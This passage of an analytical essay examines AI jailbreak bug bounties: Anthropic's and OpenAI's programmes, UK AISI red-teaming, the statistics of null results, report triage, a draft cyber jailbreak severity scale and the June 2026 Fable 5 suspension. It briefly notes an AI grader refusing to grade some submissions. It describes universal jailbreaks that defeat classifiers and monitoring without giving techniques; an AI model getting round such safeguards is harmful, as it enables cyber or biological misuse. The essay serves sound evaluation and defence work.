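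The rounds also differed, which makes the rows hard to compare. Before the third test, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. It gave participants the old questions and their marking schemes, to show them what a good answer looked like, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The extra help should have made participants more likely to find jailbreaks, which counts in favour of the later systems, unless the new questions were also harder.

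Even the number of attempts depends on a judgement about whose prompts to count. Anthropic counted prompts only from users whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might have been using their free access for something other than red-teaming.

### What the bounty missed

Participants in the third row's bounty made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the same paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest published case of a jailbreak bounty missing what it was looking for.

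Cunningham and colleagues don't name the experts or say how many hours they spent. They thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the classifiers, so the experts may have come from one of those groups. They also don't say whether the same experts later attacked the production-grade version. If the experts did and failed, that would be much stronger evidence that this version resists attack than the bounty's result is. Anthropic's January 2026 summary of the paper for a general audience omits the episode.

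That summary describes the last test as "over 1,700 cumulative hours of red-teaming", but the paper's appendix shows that it was a bounty. Anthropic paid participants up to $35,000, depending on how many questions they answered, and HackerOne helped run the programme. The precise estimate was 1,736 hours, again taken from usage logs. The test was therefore the same kind of exercise as the earlier rounds and shares their weaknesses, including the one the outside experts had exposed.

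Whether the production-grade system withstood universal jailbreaks depends on how "universal" is defined. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition in a footnote but shorten it to "a majority". The single high-risk vulnerability passed on at least six of eight questions, so it would arguably count as universal under the shorter definition, as would the other 20 high-risk vulnerabilities in the table.

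### One universal jailbreak or several

A second puzzle in the January 2026 summary is Anthropic's statement that "one universal jailbreak was found" in its bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers. The company's February 2025 post reports none in the bounty and one in the public demonstration.

The 2026 account probably refers to the demonstration as a bounty. The demonstration had cash prizes, HackerOne handled its terms, and exactly one entrant won with a universal jailbreak. The 2026 account also gives performance figures for the improved classifiers, whereas the first bounty tested the over-cautious prototype. If so, the two accounts differ only in what they call the event. Anthropic could instead mean a later round, but the figures Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design, which include four universal jailbreaks, don't fit.

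Omitting those four is the bigger problem with the sentence, because a reader of the summary would conclude that outsiders had broken the older design only once. Adding the demonstration to the first row of the table gives five universal jailbreaks, and the second row brings the total for all versions to six. The total is only a rough count, because it combines rounds with different questions and pass marks and leaves out the borderline entry, the infrastructure fault and whatever the outside experts found. Still, paid outsiders have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers, typically after a few days to a few weeks of work.

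These jailbreaks are weak evidence about the models that people use now. The production-grade classifiers were designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between December 2025 and January 2026 Anthropic ran them on that model's real traffic, where they flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic has since released newer models, and it reported that a bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak for one of them, Claude Fable 5, according to the Turkish news report *Claude Fable 5'in güvenlik korumalarının kırıldığı iddia edildi*. No detailed results on the scale of the two research papers have been found for the continuing programme that now tests Anthropic's live safeguards.

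### OpenAI's results

No results from any of OpenAI's bounties have come to light: no participant numbers, no hours and no word on whether anyone has won.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models, would be the natural place for such results, but they are published too early to include them. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out on 17 July 2025, the day OpenAI announced the bounty on that model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April 2026, the day applications opened for the GPT-5.5 round. OpenAI would have to update a card after its bounty ended or report the results in the next model's card.

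The July 2026 notice that made the programme permanent also gives no results. In the same notice, OpenAI doubled the GPT-5.5 reward with less than three weeks of testing left. Under the original terms, only one entrant could win that reward, and raising it after someone had won would make little sense, so probably nobody had won it by then. But OpenAI may equally have changed the rule, or applied the new rate to both models for convenience.

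OpenAI has disclosed more about other kinds of testing. In an account of its work with government testers, it says that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025, around the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of them led to engineering fixes. The two teams spoke about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations of its systems to help the institute test them more effectively. The institute would attack a prototype, then attack it again after OpenAI had strengthened it.

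A bounty participant normally gets much less than that. The AISI's testers could check whether a repair had worked and continue from there, while someone who submits a jailbreak to a bounty may never hear what happened to it. Unlike OpenAI's bounties, the AISI arrangement also produced a brief public statement that outsiders had found flaws and that the company had fixed some of them.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a standard AI chip, or about 80 years, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Machine time is not comparable to human time, and an automated search can spend most of its effort on attacks that a skilled person would discard at once. But the experts who beat Anthropic's two-stage classifiers also used automated tools, and a bounty participant working alone is unlikely to have nearly as much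 computing power as OpenAI used.

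## What it means when a bounty finds nothing

Before Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, participants in a bug bounty attacked it for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Independent testers had not found one either, and SecurityWeek wrote that this underscored "the robustness of the safeguards". Whether the results show that the safeguards are robust depends on how often a bounty of that size would find nothing even if the safeguards were weak, which simple arithmetic can estimate.

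### How much 1,000 hours can rule out

Suppose every hour of attack has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, regardless of who is working or what they have already tried. If people find *λ* jailbreaks per hour on average, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This chance falls as *λ* rises, so finding nothing is evidence against high rates. Researchers usually rule out any rate at which the search would find nothing less than 5% of the time. Solving e^(−*λT*) = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *λ* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*.

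For 1,000 hours, the upper limit is therefore three jailbreaks per thousand hours. At that rate, the same group would have a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of finding at least one jailbreak in another 1,000 hours, and the null result can't rule that rate out.

| Hours without a find | 95% upper limit, finds per 1,000 hours | Chance that another 1,000 hours succeeds at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
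| 1,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

To bring the last figure down to 10%, a developer would need about 15 people attacking full-time for a year without success.

The upper limit is pessimistic, and the true rate could be much lower. A more moderate figure is the rate at which a 1,000-hour bounty would find nothing half the time, which is about 0.7 universal jailbreaks per thousand hours, or one for every 1,440 hours of work.

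Anthropic's first bounty roughly fits the 3,000-hour row. At the researchers' central estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit falls to 0.63 per thousand hours and the chance of success in another 1,000 hours falls to 47%. However, the researchers excluded the report that exploited a fault in the surrounding software. Counting it would raise the 3,000-hour limit from 1 to about 1.6 per thousand hours. Uncertainty about the hours or a single report can therefore change the limit by more than half.

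When a bounty finds one jailbreak, the result sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rate of discovery. Participants in the public demonstration of February 2025 found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.57 expected finds, or between 0.007 and 1.5 per thousand hours. A universal jailbreak could therefore take anywhere from about 660 to about 146,000 hours of work on average.

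The two results therefore can't show that Fable 5 is harder to break than the demonstration system. If both systems had the demonstration's observed rate of one find per 3,700 hours, a 1,000-hour bounty would still find nothing 76% of the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that governments, private firms and the company's own staff attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", and that these tests showed the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. That may well be right, but the bounty could have contributed only a small part of the evidence.

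Anthropic's launch announcement also did not include the number of lesser finds. It defined a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that let a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards.

### An hour of attack is not a fixed unit

The calculation treats all hours alike, which was a poor approximation in the public demonstration. The four people or teams who passed every level needed only about 50 hours each, while all participants together spent 3,700. A malicious user with their ability would expect to search for closer to 50 hours than 3,700.

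A bounty can find nothing even when a capable attacker would probably succeed. Suppose that 2% of the people a bounty might invite can find a universal jailbreak, after 50 hours of work on average, and that the other 98% never will. If 40 people each work for 25 hours, for a total of 1,000 hours, the bounty has a 73% chance of finding nothing. But an attacker from the capable 2% who worked for 150 hours would have a 95% chance of success.

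People also get better with practice. Each of the four successful entrants in the demonstration needed at least 33 hours. If every successful attack took at least that long, 100 people working ten hours each would find nothing, while 20 people working 50 hours each might well succeed, even though both groups would have worked 1,000 hours in total. The published total for the Fable 5 bounty doesn't show how long each participant worked.

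Some of those hours probably duplicated others. If 100 people each spend five of their ten hours on the same well-known techniques, those 500 hours test little more than one person's five hours would. That leaves about 505 hours of distinct searching, and the upper limit rises from three finds per thousand hours to almost six. NDAs can add to the duplication by stopping participants from sharing what has already failed.

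A real attacker may also have far more time and money. Ten specialists employed by a state for a year would work about 20,000 hours and, at the demonstration's observed rate, find about five universal jailbreaks. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AISI's testing, emphasises that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. A rate measured in one test may therefore be too low six months later.

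On the other hand, most malicious users are probably less skilled than the people a developer invites, and they risk losing their accounts. The 3/*T* limit may be too high for a typical malicious user and too low for the most capable ones, who matter more when a single success could cause mass harm.

Strong safeguards can discourage people from looking for their weaknesses. If a universal jailbreak takes 333 hours on average, Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 works out at $105 an hour. If it takes 3,700 hours, the reward is less than $10 an hour for someone who doesn't know whether they are unusually good at it. A developer that strengthens its safeguards without raising the reward may run more bounties that find nothing, partly because good attackers have gone elsewhere.

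### What ordinary bug bounties suggest

Research on software bounties supports some of these worries. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The rate of discovery typically peaked within weeks of launch, then declined in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is time since launch. On that curve, a programme with 20 finds in its first week would have about eight in its tenth. Some programmes departed from the pattern, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

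Bug bounty programmes with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. But each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme, because every further bug was harder to find. Later bugs earned higher rewards, but not enough to make up for the added difficulty. On the fitted curve, the expected payoff from a researcher's tenth bug was about a third of the payoff from the first, so it made sense to move to another programme. Existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones launched. If a long-running jailbreak bounty stops receiving reports, its participants may have left.

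To explain the pattern, Maillart and colleagues theorize that each person finds the bugs that suit their particular skills and habits, then runs out. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping people who have already done well. They also think private programmes, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties, face a harder task because selecting participants shrinks the pool.

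If the same holds for jailbreaks, 1,000 hours from a new group should be more informative than 1,000 hours from people who have already attacked several versions of the same classifiers. OpenAI makes nearly the opposite case for the private firms that test its models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that red-teamers who work with the company over many launches can learn how its safeguards work and develop their techniques.

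Both could be right, because the targets differ. Ordinary software can contain hundreds of separate bugs, so a newcomer has a good chance of finding one that nobody has noticed. A universal jailbreak of a well-defended model seems to take long practice, which favours veterans. The software study also can't show that recruiting more people leads to more discoveries, since programmes with many easy bugs may attract more people. It had no data on how long people searched, whereas Anthropic estimates this from its usage logs. Anthropic could therefore compare what newcomers and veterans find per hour, and publish the comparison without revealing any technique.

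### Estimating what nobody has found

Even a well-measured search rate doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. A better clue is how often independent searchers find the same ones. Ecologists use this idea to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks and another finds 10, with six in common. The second team has rediscovered half of the first team's jailbreaks. If its search was a fair sample, it has probably found about half of all jailbreaks, so the total is about 20. The teams have found 16 different ones between them, so about four remain. If they had only one in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 120, with 99 still undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap.

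The estimate is fragile when the overlap is small, because one more shared jailbreak in the second case would halve the total to 60. It also assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. Two teams tend to find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of how many remain too low. Teams with different specialities would overlap less, which would make the estimate too high. Someone also has to decide when two prompts count as the same jailbreak.

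The overlap also drops to zero if the developer fixes the first team's jailbreaks before the second team starts, because the second team cannot rediscover them. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep an unrepaired copy of the system and let both teams attack it.

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the developer could still compare lesser finds to estimate how much the search missed. One of Anthropic's rounds produced 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. If most were variants of two or three techniques that many participants had found independently, the search had probably found most of what was there. If they were 13 unrelated techniques, each found by only one person, many more probably remained. Readers can't tell which was the case from the published counts alone.

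Developers are best placed to collect the data. Anthropic pays only for novel universal jailbreaks, so it must already check whether reports duplicate each other. OpenAI paid the full prize only once in its GPT-5.5 round, so a second finder had little reason to report the same jailbreak.

Participants can't fill the gap themselves because NDAs prevent them from comparing findings publicly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports and publish how often they occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing. Still, such an organisation could also publish overlap counts and check whether people attacking different companies' models were finding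 the same techniques.

### Other searches, different results

Other groups have looked for universal jailbreaks in recent models, and some found them quickly. OpenAI reports that the UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The Decoder reported that the institute developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

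| Searcher | Model and subject | Method | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty participants | Fable 5; apparently cyber | More than 1,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak | SecurityWeek |
| UK AISI | Fable 5; cyber | Brief initial test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.5; cyber | Six hours of development | Universal jailbreak | The Decoder |
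| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol; cyber | Several rounds with inside information | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
| FAR.AI | Four frontier models | Combinations of simple public techniques | Tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two models | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

The institute's few hours and the bounty's 1,000 were spent on different models with different safeguards, and the institute had much better access, so the gap doesn't show that bounty participants are poor attackers. For GPT-5.6, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that checks for harmful content, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They also had two years of experience from testing other models, which isn't included in those hours.

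The institute's work on Fable 5 is a better comparison because the tester is the same. Anthropic said that by launch the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not completed one. Fable 5 may therefore have been harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or the institute may have had less time or less access. The institute's progress in such a short test is also a reason to treat the bounty's null result with caution. On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but said expert researchers were still looking.

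FAR.AI's results show that the meaning of a bounty that finds nothing depends heavily on the model. The two models in which FAR.AI found so many universal jailbreaks were presumably Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two that failed its leaderboard test. If a bounty for a model that easy to jailbreak reported no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours, the most likely explanation would be that the bounty was badly run.

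GPT-5.6 Sol is the most revealing case, because it withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not the institute's. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between the institute's rounds, so the two groups may not have attacked identical systems. Even so, the institute most likely succeeded because it had better methods and access. Specialists who know how a model's safeguards work can still break it within hours, even if it resists every cheap, public attack.

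OpenAI's automated search also found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after repairs it succeeded on none. This shows that the repairs worked against one attack, but the UK AISI expects further red-teaming to find jailbreaks similar to the ones it reported.

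These comparisons mostly concern cyber attacks, and biological safeguards may be stronger. On a deliberately difficult set, OpenAI's real-time monitoring caught 94.8% of biological cases and 80.6% of cyber cases. The institute's success against GPT-5.6 is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI's biological bounty would turn out.

### The developers' reply

Neither company claims that its safeguards are unbreakable. Anthropic says it aims to make universal jailbreaks take a lot of resources to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and shut down any attack that succeeds. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to support this monitoring. On this view, a bounty measures the resources an attack takes, and a null result is useful even though a jailbreak probably exists.

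The arithmetic partly supports that reading. If 1,000 hours produce nothing, the same 95% limit implies that a universal jailbreak takes at least 333 hours of similar work on average. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000, which would deter most individuals but not a well-funded criminal group. A skilled attacker might pay much less, for the reasons above. If the technique then spreads, only the first attacker has to pay. Anthropic allows for this in its draft severity scale, where a technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, but one that is already public gets the full score.

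Monitoring should make misuse harder still. OpenAI can ban accounts that cross its risk thresholds or remove their access to sensitive capabilities. It argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required would rise exponentially if an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one. It makes a similar argument about biology, hypothesising that attackers would need repeated help with problems along the way.

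Repeated use helps the defender when each request has an independent chance of detection. If monitoring catches 80.6% of harmful requests, someone who sends five would get all of them through only about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak is designed to make the monitoring fail in the same way every time, so the chances are no longer independent. Some of the UK AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, which OpenAI's argument about rising costs assumes an attacker can't achieve.

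The reply also relies on rapid repair. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company has also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock. This is good evidence that it can act quickly on a report, but a malicious user wouldn't send one, and this is no evidence that monitoring would have caught the technique without a report.

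Nor can a quick repair or a ban take back a biological answer that the attacker has already saved.

A bounty could test this part of the defence. The developer would give some participants accounts that looked like ordinary customers', without telling its monitoring staff which ones they were, and use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions. It could then measure how many answers each participant got before anyone noticed, and how long the repair took. Anthropic's continuing programme aims in part to test its monitoring, but the company does not appear to have published any detection times.

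## Telling serious findings from noise

Someone has to read the reports that a jailbreak bounty brings in and decide which ones matter. Taking a harmless report seriously wastes a few days of the developer's work, but dismissing a dangerous one leaves the flaw open, and the developer may go on believing that its experts have checked it and found nothing.

### Kinds of noise

The model's answer in a report is often harmless, even when it looks alarming in a screenshot, because a textbook or search engine would have supplied the same information. Graders can check this by looking for the information elsewhere, but they need to know the field well enough to know where to look.

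Wrong or incomplete answers are harder to reject because they often read well. In cybersecurity, a grader can sometimes run the code to check it. Nobody can safely test instructions for growing a pathogen, so biology graders have to rely on expert judgement or compare the answer with a reference. An unreliable answer may still be useful to an expert. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lowers the score when only some of a technique's outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, which would stop most novices but might only slow an expert down.

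Deciding whether to pay for a report is separate from deciding whether to fix the flaw it describes, because duplicate reports and known techniques can still point to real flaws. A second report of the same jailbreak is noise to whoever pays the reward, but it shows the developer that the flaw is easy to find. Anthropic's continuing programme pays only for novel universal jailbreaks, so a published technique that still works on the live system may earn nothing. It would still be a hole in the safeguards, and arguably a more urgent one because more people know about it.

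Some reports are written by an AI system and checked by nobody, and they can describe a jailbreak that never happened. Even a careful person can credit an answer to the wrong model. This is an easy mistake to make with Fable 5 because when its classifiers block a request, Anthropic now sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Some real findings never reach a grader. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak report to the right team. They say they have had to contact people they knew personally, which researchers without such contacts can't do.

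### What happened at curl

The best-documented case of a bounty struggling with noise is that of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to the Linux news site LWN, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies before he stopped paying for reports. He first required reporters to disclose any use of AI, but they stopped doing so after a handful of reports. Banning AI users failed because they could return under new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project announced the end of its bounty in January 2026, and Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the shutdown to 1 February.

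When curl returned to HackerOne in March, junk reports had largely stopped. Almost every report still showed signs of AI, but most were now very good. Stenberg says the number of reports doubled again and about 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who submitted unchecked text hoping to be paid. But AI tools also improved at the same time, so we can't tell from curl's experience which change mattered more.

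Higher-quality reports did not necessarily describe more serious problems. In another post, Stenberg (2026) describes 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last got the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's findings, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but that it labelled far too many findings as vulnerabilities.

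A jailbreak bounty could easily have the same problem. The equivalent of an ordinary bug is a real, well-documented jailbreak that gives an attacker no uplift, and rejecting it takes more expertise than rejecting obvious junk. Volume should be less of a worry for the vetted biological programmes. Anthropic's first bounty produced 113 reports in two months, few enough for a small team to read every one. Its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is open to a much wider group, so it is more at risk of receiving too many reports.

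### When serious reports are rare

Even an accurate grader will mostly raise false alarms if serious findings are rare enough. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, one of which is serious, and its grader flags 90% of serious reports and 1% of the rest. On average, the grader will flag 0.9 serious reports and 9.99 others (1% of 999), so about 92% of its flags (9.99/10.89) will be false alarms.

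Vetting and expert review both raise that share. The table is based on the assumptions that vetting removes 900 worthless submissions and keeps the serious one, and that an expert who reads the flagged reports accepts 95% of the serious ones and 5% of the others.

| Procedure | Serious reports accepted, on average | False alarms accepted | Share of accepted reports that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
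| Grader alone | 0.90 | 9.99 | 8% |
| Vetting, then grader | 0.90 | 0.99 | 48% |
| Grader, then expert | 0.86 | 0.50 | 63% |
| Vetting, grader and expert | 0.86 | 0.05 | 95% |

Every filter adds another chance of losing the serious finding, so the last row is not as good as it looks. With the grader alone, the developer misses the serious report 10% of the time, and adding the expert raises this to 14.5%. If vetting also turns away the person with the finding one time in five, the developer will miss it almost a third of the time. The bounty's records would not show the findings lost to vetting, because the people turned away never filed a report.

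A developer worried about mass harm should therefore accept more false alarms from its first grader so that it misses fewer serious reports. If the grader flagged 99% of serious reports and 5% of the rest, experts would read about 51 reports instead of 11, and only 2% of those would be serious. But the grader would miss the serious one only 1% of the time. Reading forty extra reports is worthwhile when the alternative might be leaving a route to a biological weapon unrepaired.

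The arithmetic treats the expert's mistakes as independent of the grader's, but they won't be if both follow the same marking scheme. An expert who applies the scheme faithfully will repeat its mistakes, such as undervaluing a narrow jailbreak.

### An automated grader's mistakes

Anthropic had to grade thousands of attempts quickly during its public demonstration in February 2025, so it used Claude. Claude compared each jailbroken answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and passed the submission if the two shared enough detail.

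The grader sometimes refused to grade submissions, presumably because they contained harmful material. Anthropic found that it had refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. About 1% of the refused submissions on that question would have passed if Anthropic had regraded them using a model trained not to refuse and an extra step to decode disguised answers. Across all questions, rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of outcomes.

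In most of these cases, participants ran the grader again. Anthropic also corrected the errors and regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Regrading these two made sense because a single wrong mark could have changed the number of people who beat the system.

The 0.26% is a bit odd, however, because wrongly refused passes on the fourth question amount to only about 0.1% of the submissions on that question. Most of the changed outcomes must have had another cause, which Anthropic doesn't explain. It also doesn't say how many of the changes turned a fail into a pass.

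The figure also measures only how far the grader disagreed with a repaired version of itself, so it could be tiny even if both versions were often wrong about chemistry. If the unguarded model made a mistake and the jailbroken answer repeated it, the overlap would count in the answer's favour. To find such errors, the company would need chemists to grade a sample of answers without seeing Claude's verdicts.

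In biology, RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that its automated grader matched human experts in preliminary tests when both used the same scoring rubrics. RAND says a more rigorous study is needed. Agreement between the grader and the experts also can't show that the rubrics measure the right things, since both used the same ones.

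### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

A pass mark can be used to award prizes, but not to decide which jailbreak a developer should fix first or when a government should worry. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is meant for those decisions. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

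Graders reach a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond the attacker's existing tools |
| Breadth | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
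| Discoverability | Already public, or almost as easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Graders may raise that level, for example when the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unrepaired one, but they may not lower it.

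Anthropic's Log4Shell examples, mentioned earlier, show how much a rating depends on the first axis. The model does essentially the same thing in 2021 and today, but the rating drops to zero because other tools can now do it too. Ratings therefore need dates, and old reports need regrading. A rating can also fall when another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because a jailbreak of the better-guarded model then adds less. That is realistic, since attackers would presumably use the less guarded model, but it also lets each developer cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to rate its own jailbreaks lower.

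The fourth axis, discoverability, has a more serious problem. A technique scores zero on it if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, even if someone else could find it in an afternoon, but would get full marks once it was public. Secrecy can therefore lower a jailbreak's rating without making it less powerful, and developers can impose that secrecy by requiring NDAs.

This rule makes some sense for triage, because a public technique may already be in use, while one that only its finder and the developer know about can probably wait until next week. But the rule assumes that nobody else will find the technique. When Anthropic first outlined the scale on 30 June, it based discoverability on specialist knowledge and on whether the technique was already widely known, and didn't mention confidentiality. It would be better to score how hard a technique is to find and record separately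 who knows about it. Graders could then move a secret but easy-to-find jailbreak down the queue without calling it less severe.

Software security shows the risk of relying too heavily on such scores. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, although the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The government has since moved to a method that gives more weight to circumstances. The CJS draft has similar gaps. It would give a technique the same score whether the jailbroken model was a customer-service chatbot or an agent with access to a company's live systems.

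### Rating biological answers

No equivalent public scale exists for biological jailbreaks, but several groups have tried to sort biological information by danger. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed attempt, a benchmark of 542 prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review.

The prompts fall into three sets. The 249 in the most dangerous set concern a narrow range of topics with catastrophic potential, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users. Another 149 concern research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them.

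BioTIER could give bounties something they lack, a public way to describe how dangerous a question is. A developer could report that a jailbreak worked on prompts from the most dangerous set without revealing any of them, which would be more informative than "six of eight questions". Marshall and colleagues also label each prompt with the skill of the person likely to ask it. Those labels would help a grader separate answers that are useful to novices from those that only a specialist could use. However, BioTIER tests whether a model refuses a direct question, so it isn't a scale for jailbreaks, and it doesn't grade how accurate an answer is or how much it would help someone.

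Another bounty scores answers and techniques separately. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10 according to how many models and companies it affects, how well it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. A test of the output decides whether a submission is eligible. In the biological test, software checks for expected topics and numerical details, and an answer needs at least 70% to pass. This check is quick and consistent, but an answer with the right topics and the wrong numbers could probably still earn many of the points.

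Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology than in software. A tester can ask five other models to find the same software flaw and have the results the same day. Researchers may need a laboratory trial lasting weeks to learn whether a biological answer gives someone more help than the internet would, and the result can still be ambiguous, as it was in the novice trial by Hong and colleagues.

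### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was took a commercial model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Soon afterwards, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator made the public jailbreak claim described earlier, which concerned cyber attacks and chemistry. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition makes severity part of what counts as a jailbreak, so a developer can deny that a jailbreak happened when it means that the jailbreak was minor. Under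 the CJS scale, Anthropic could have rated it CJS-0 and explained why.

The claim that led to the suspension came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

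The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before Anthropic made either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all of them.

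Anthropic protested the same day. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

David Sacks, who used to be the administration's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account on Saturday. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak that bypassed the barriers separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, as quoted by New Kerala (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, he also claimed that the administration had issued the order "reluctantly"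 and would lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

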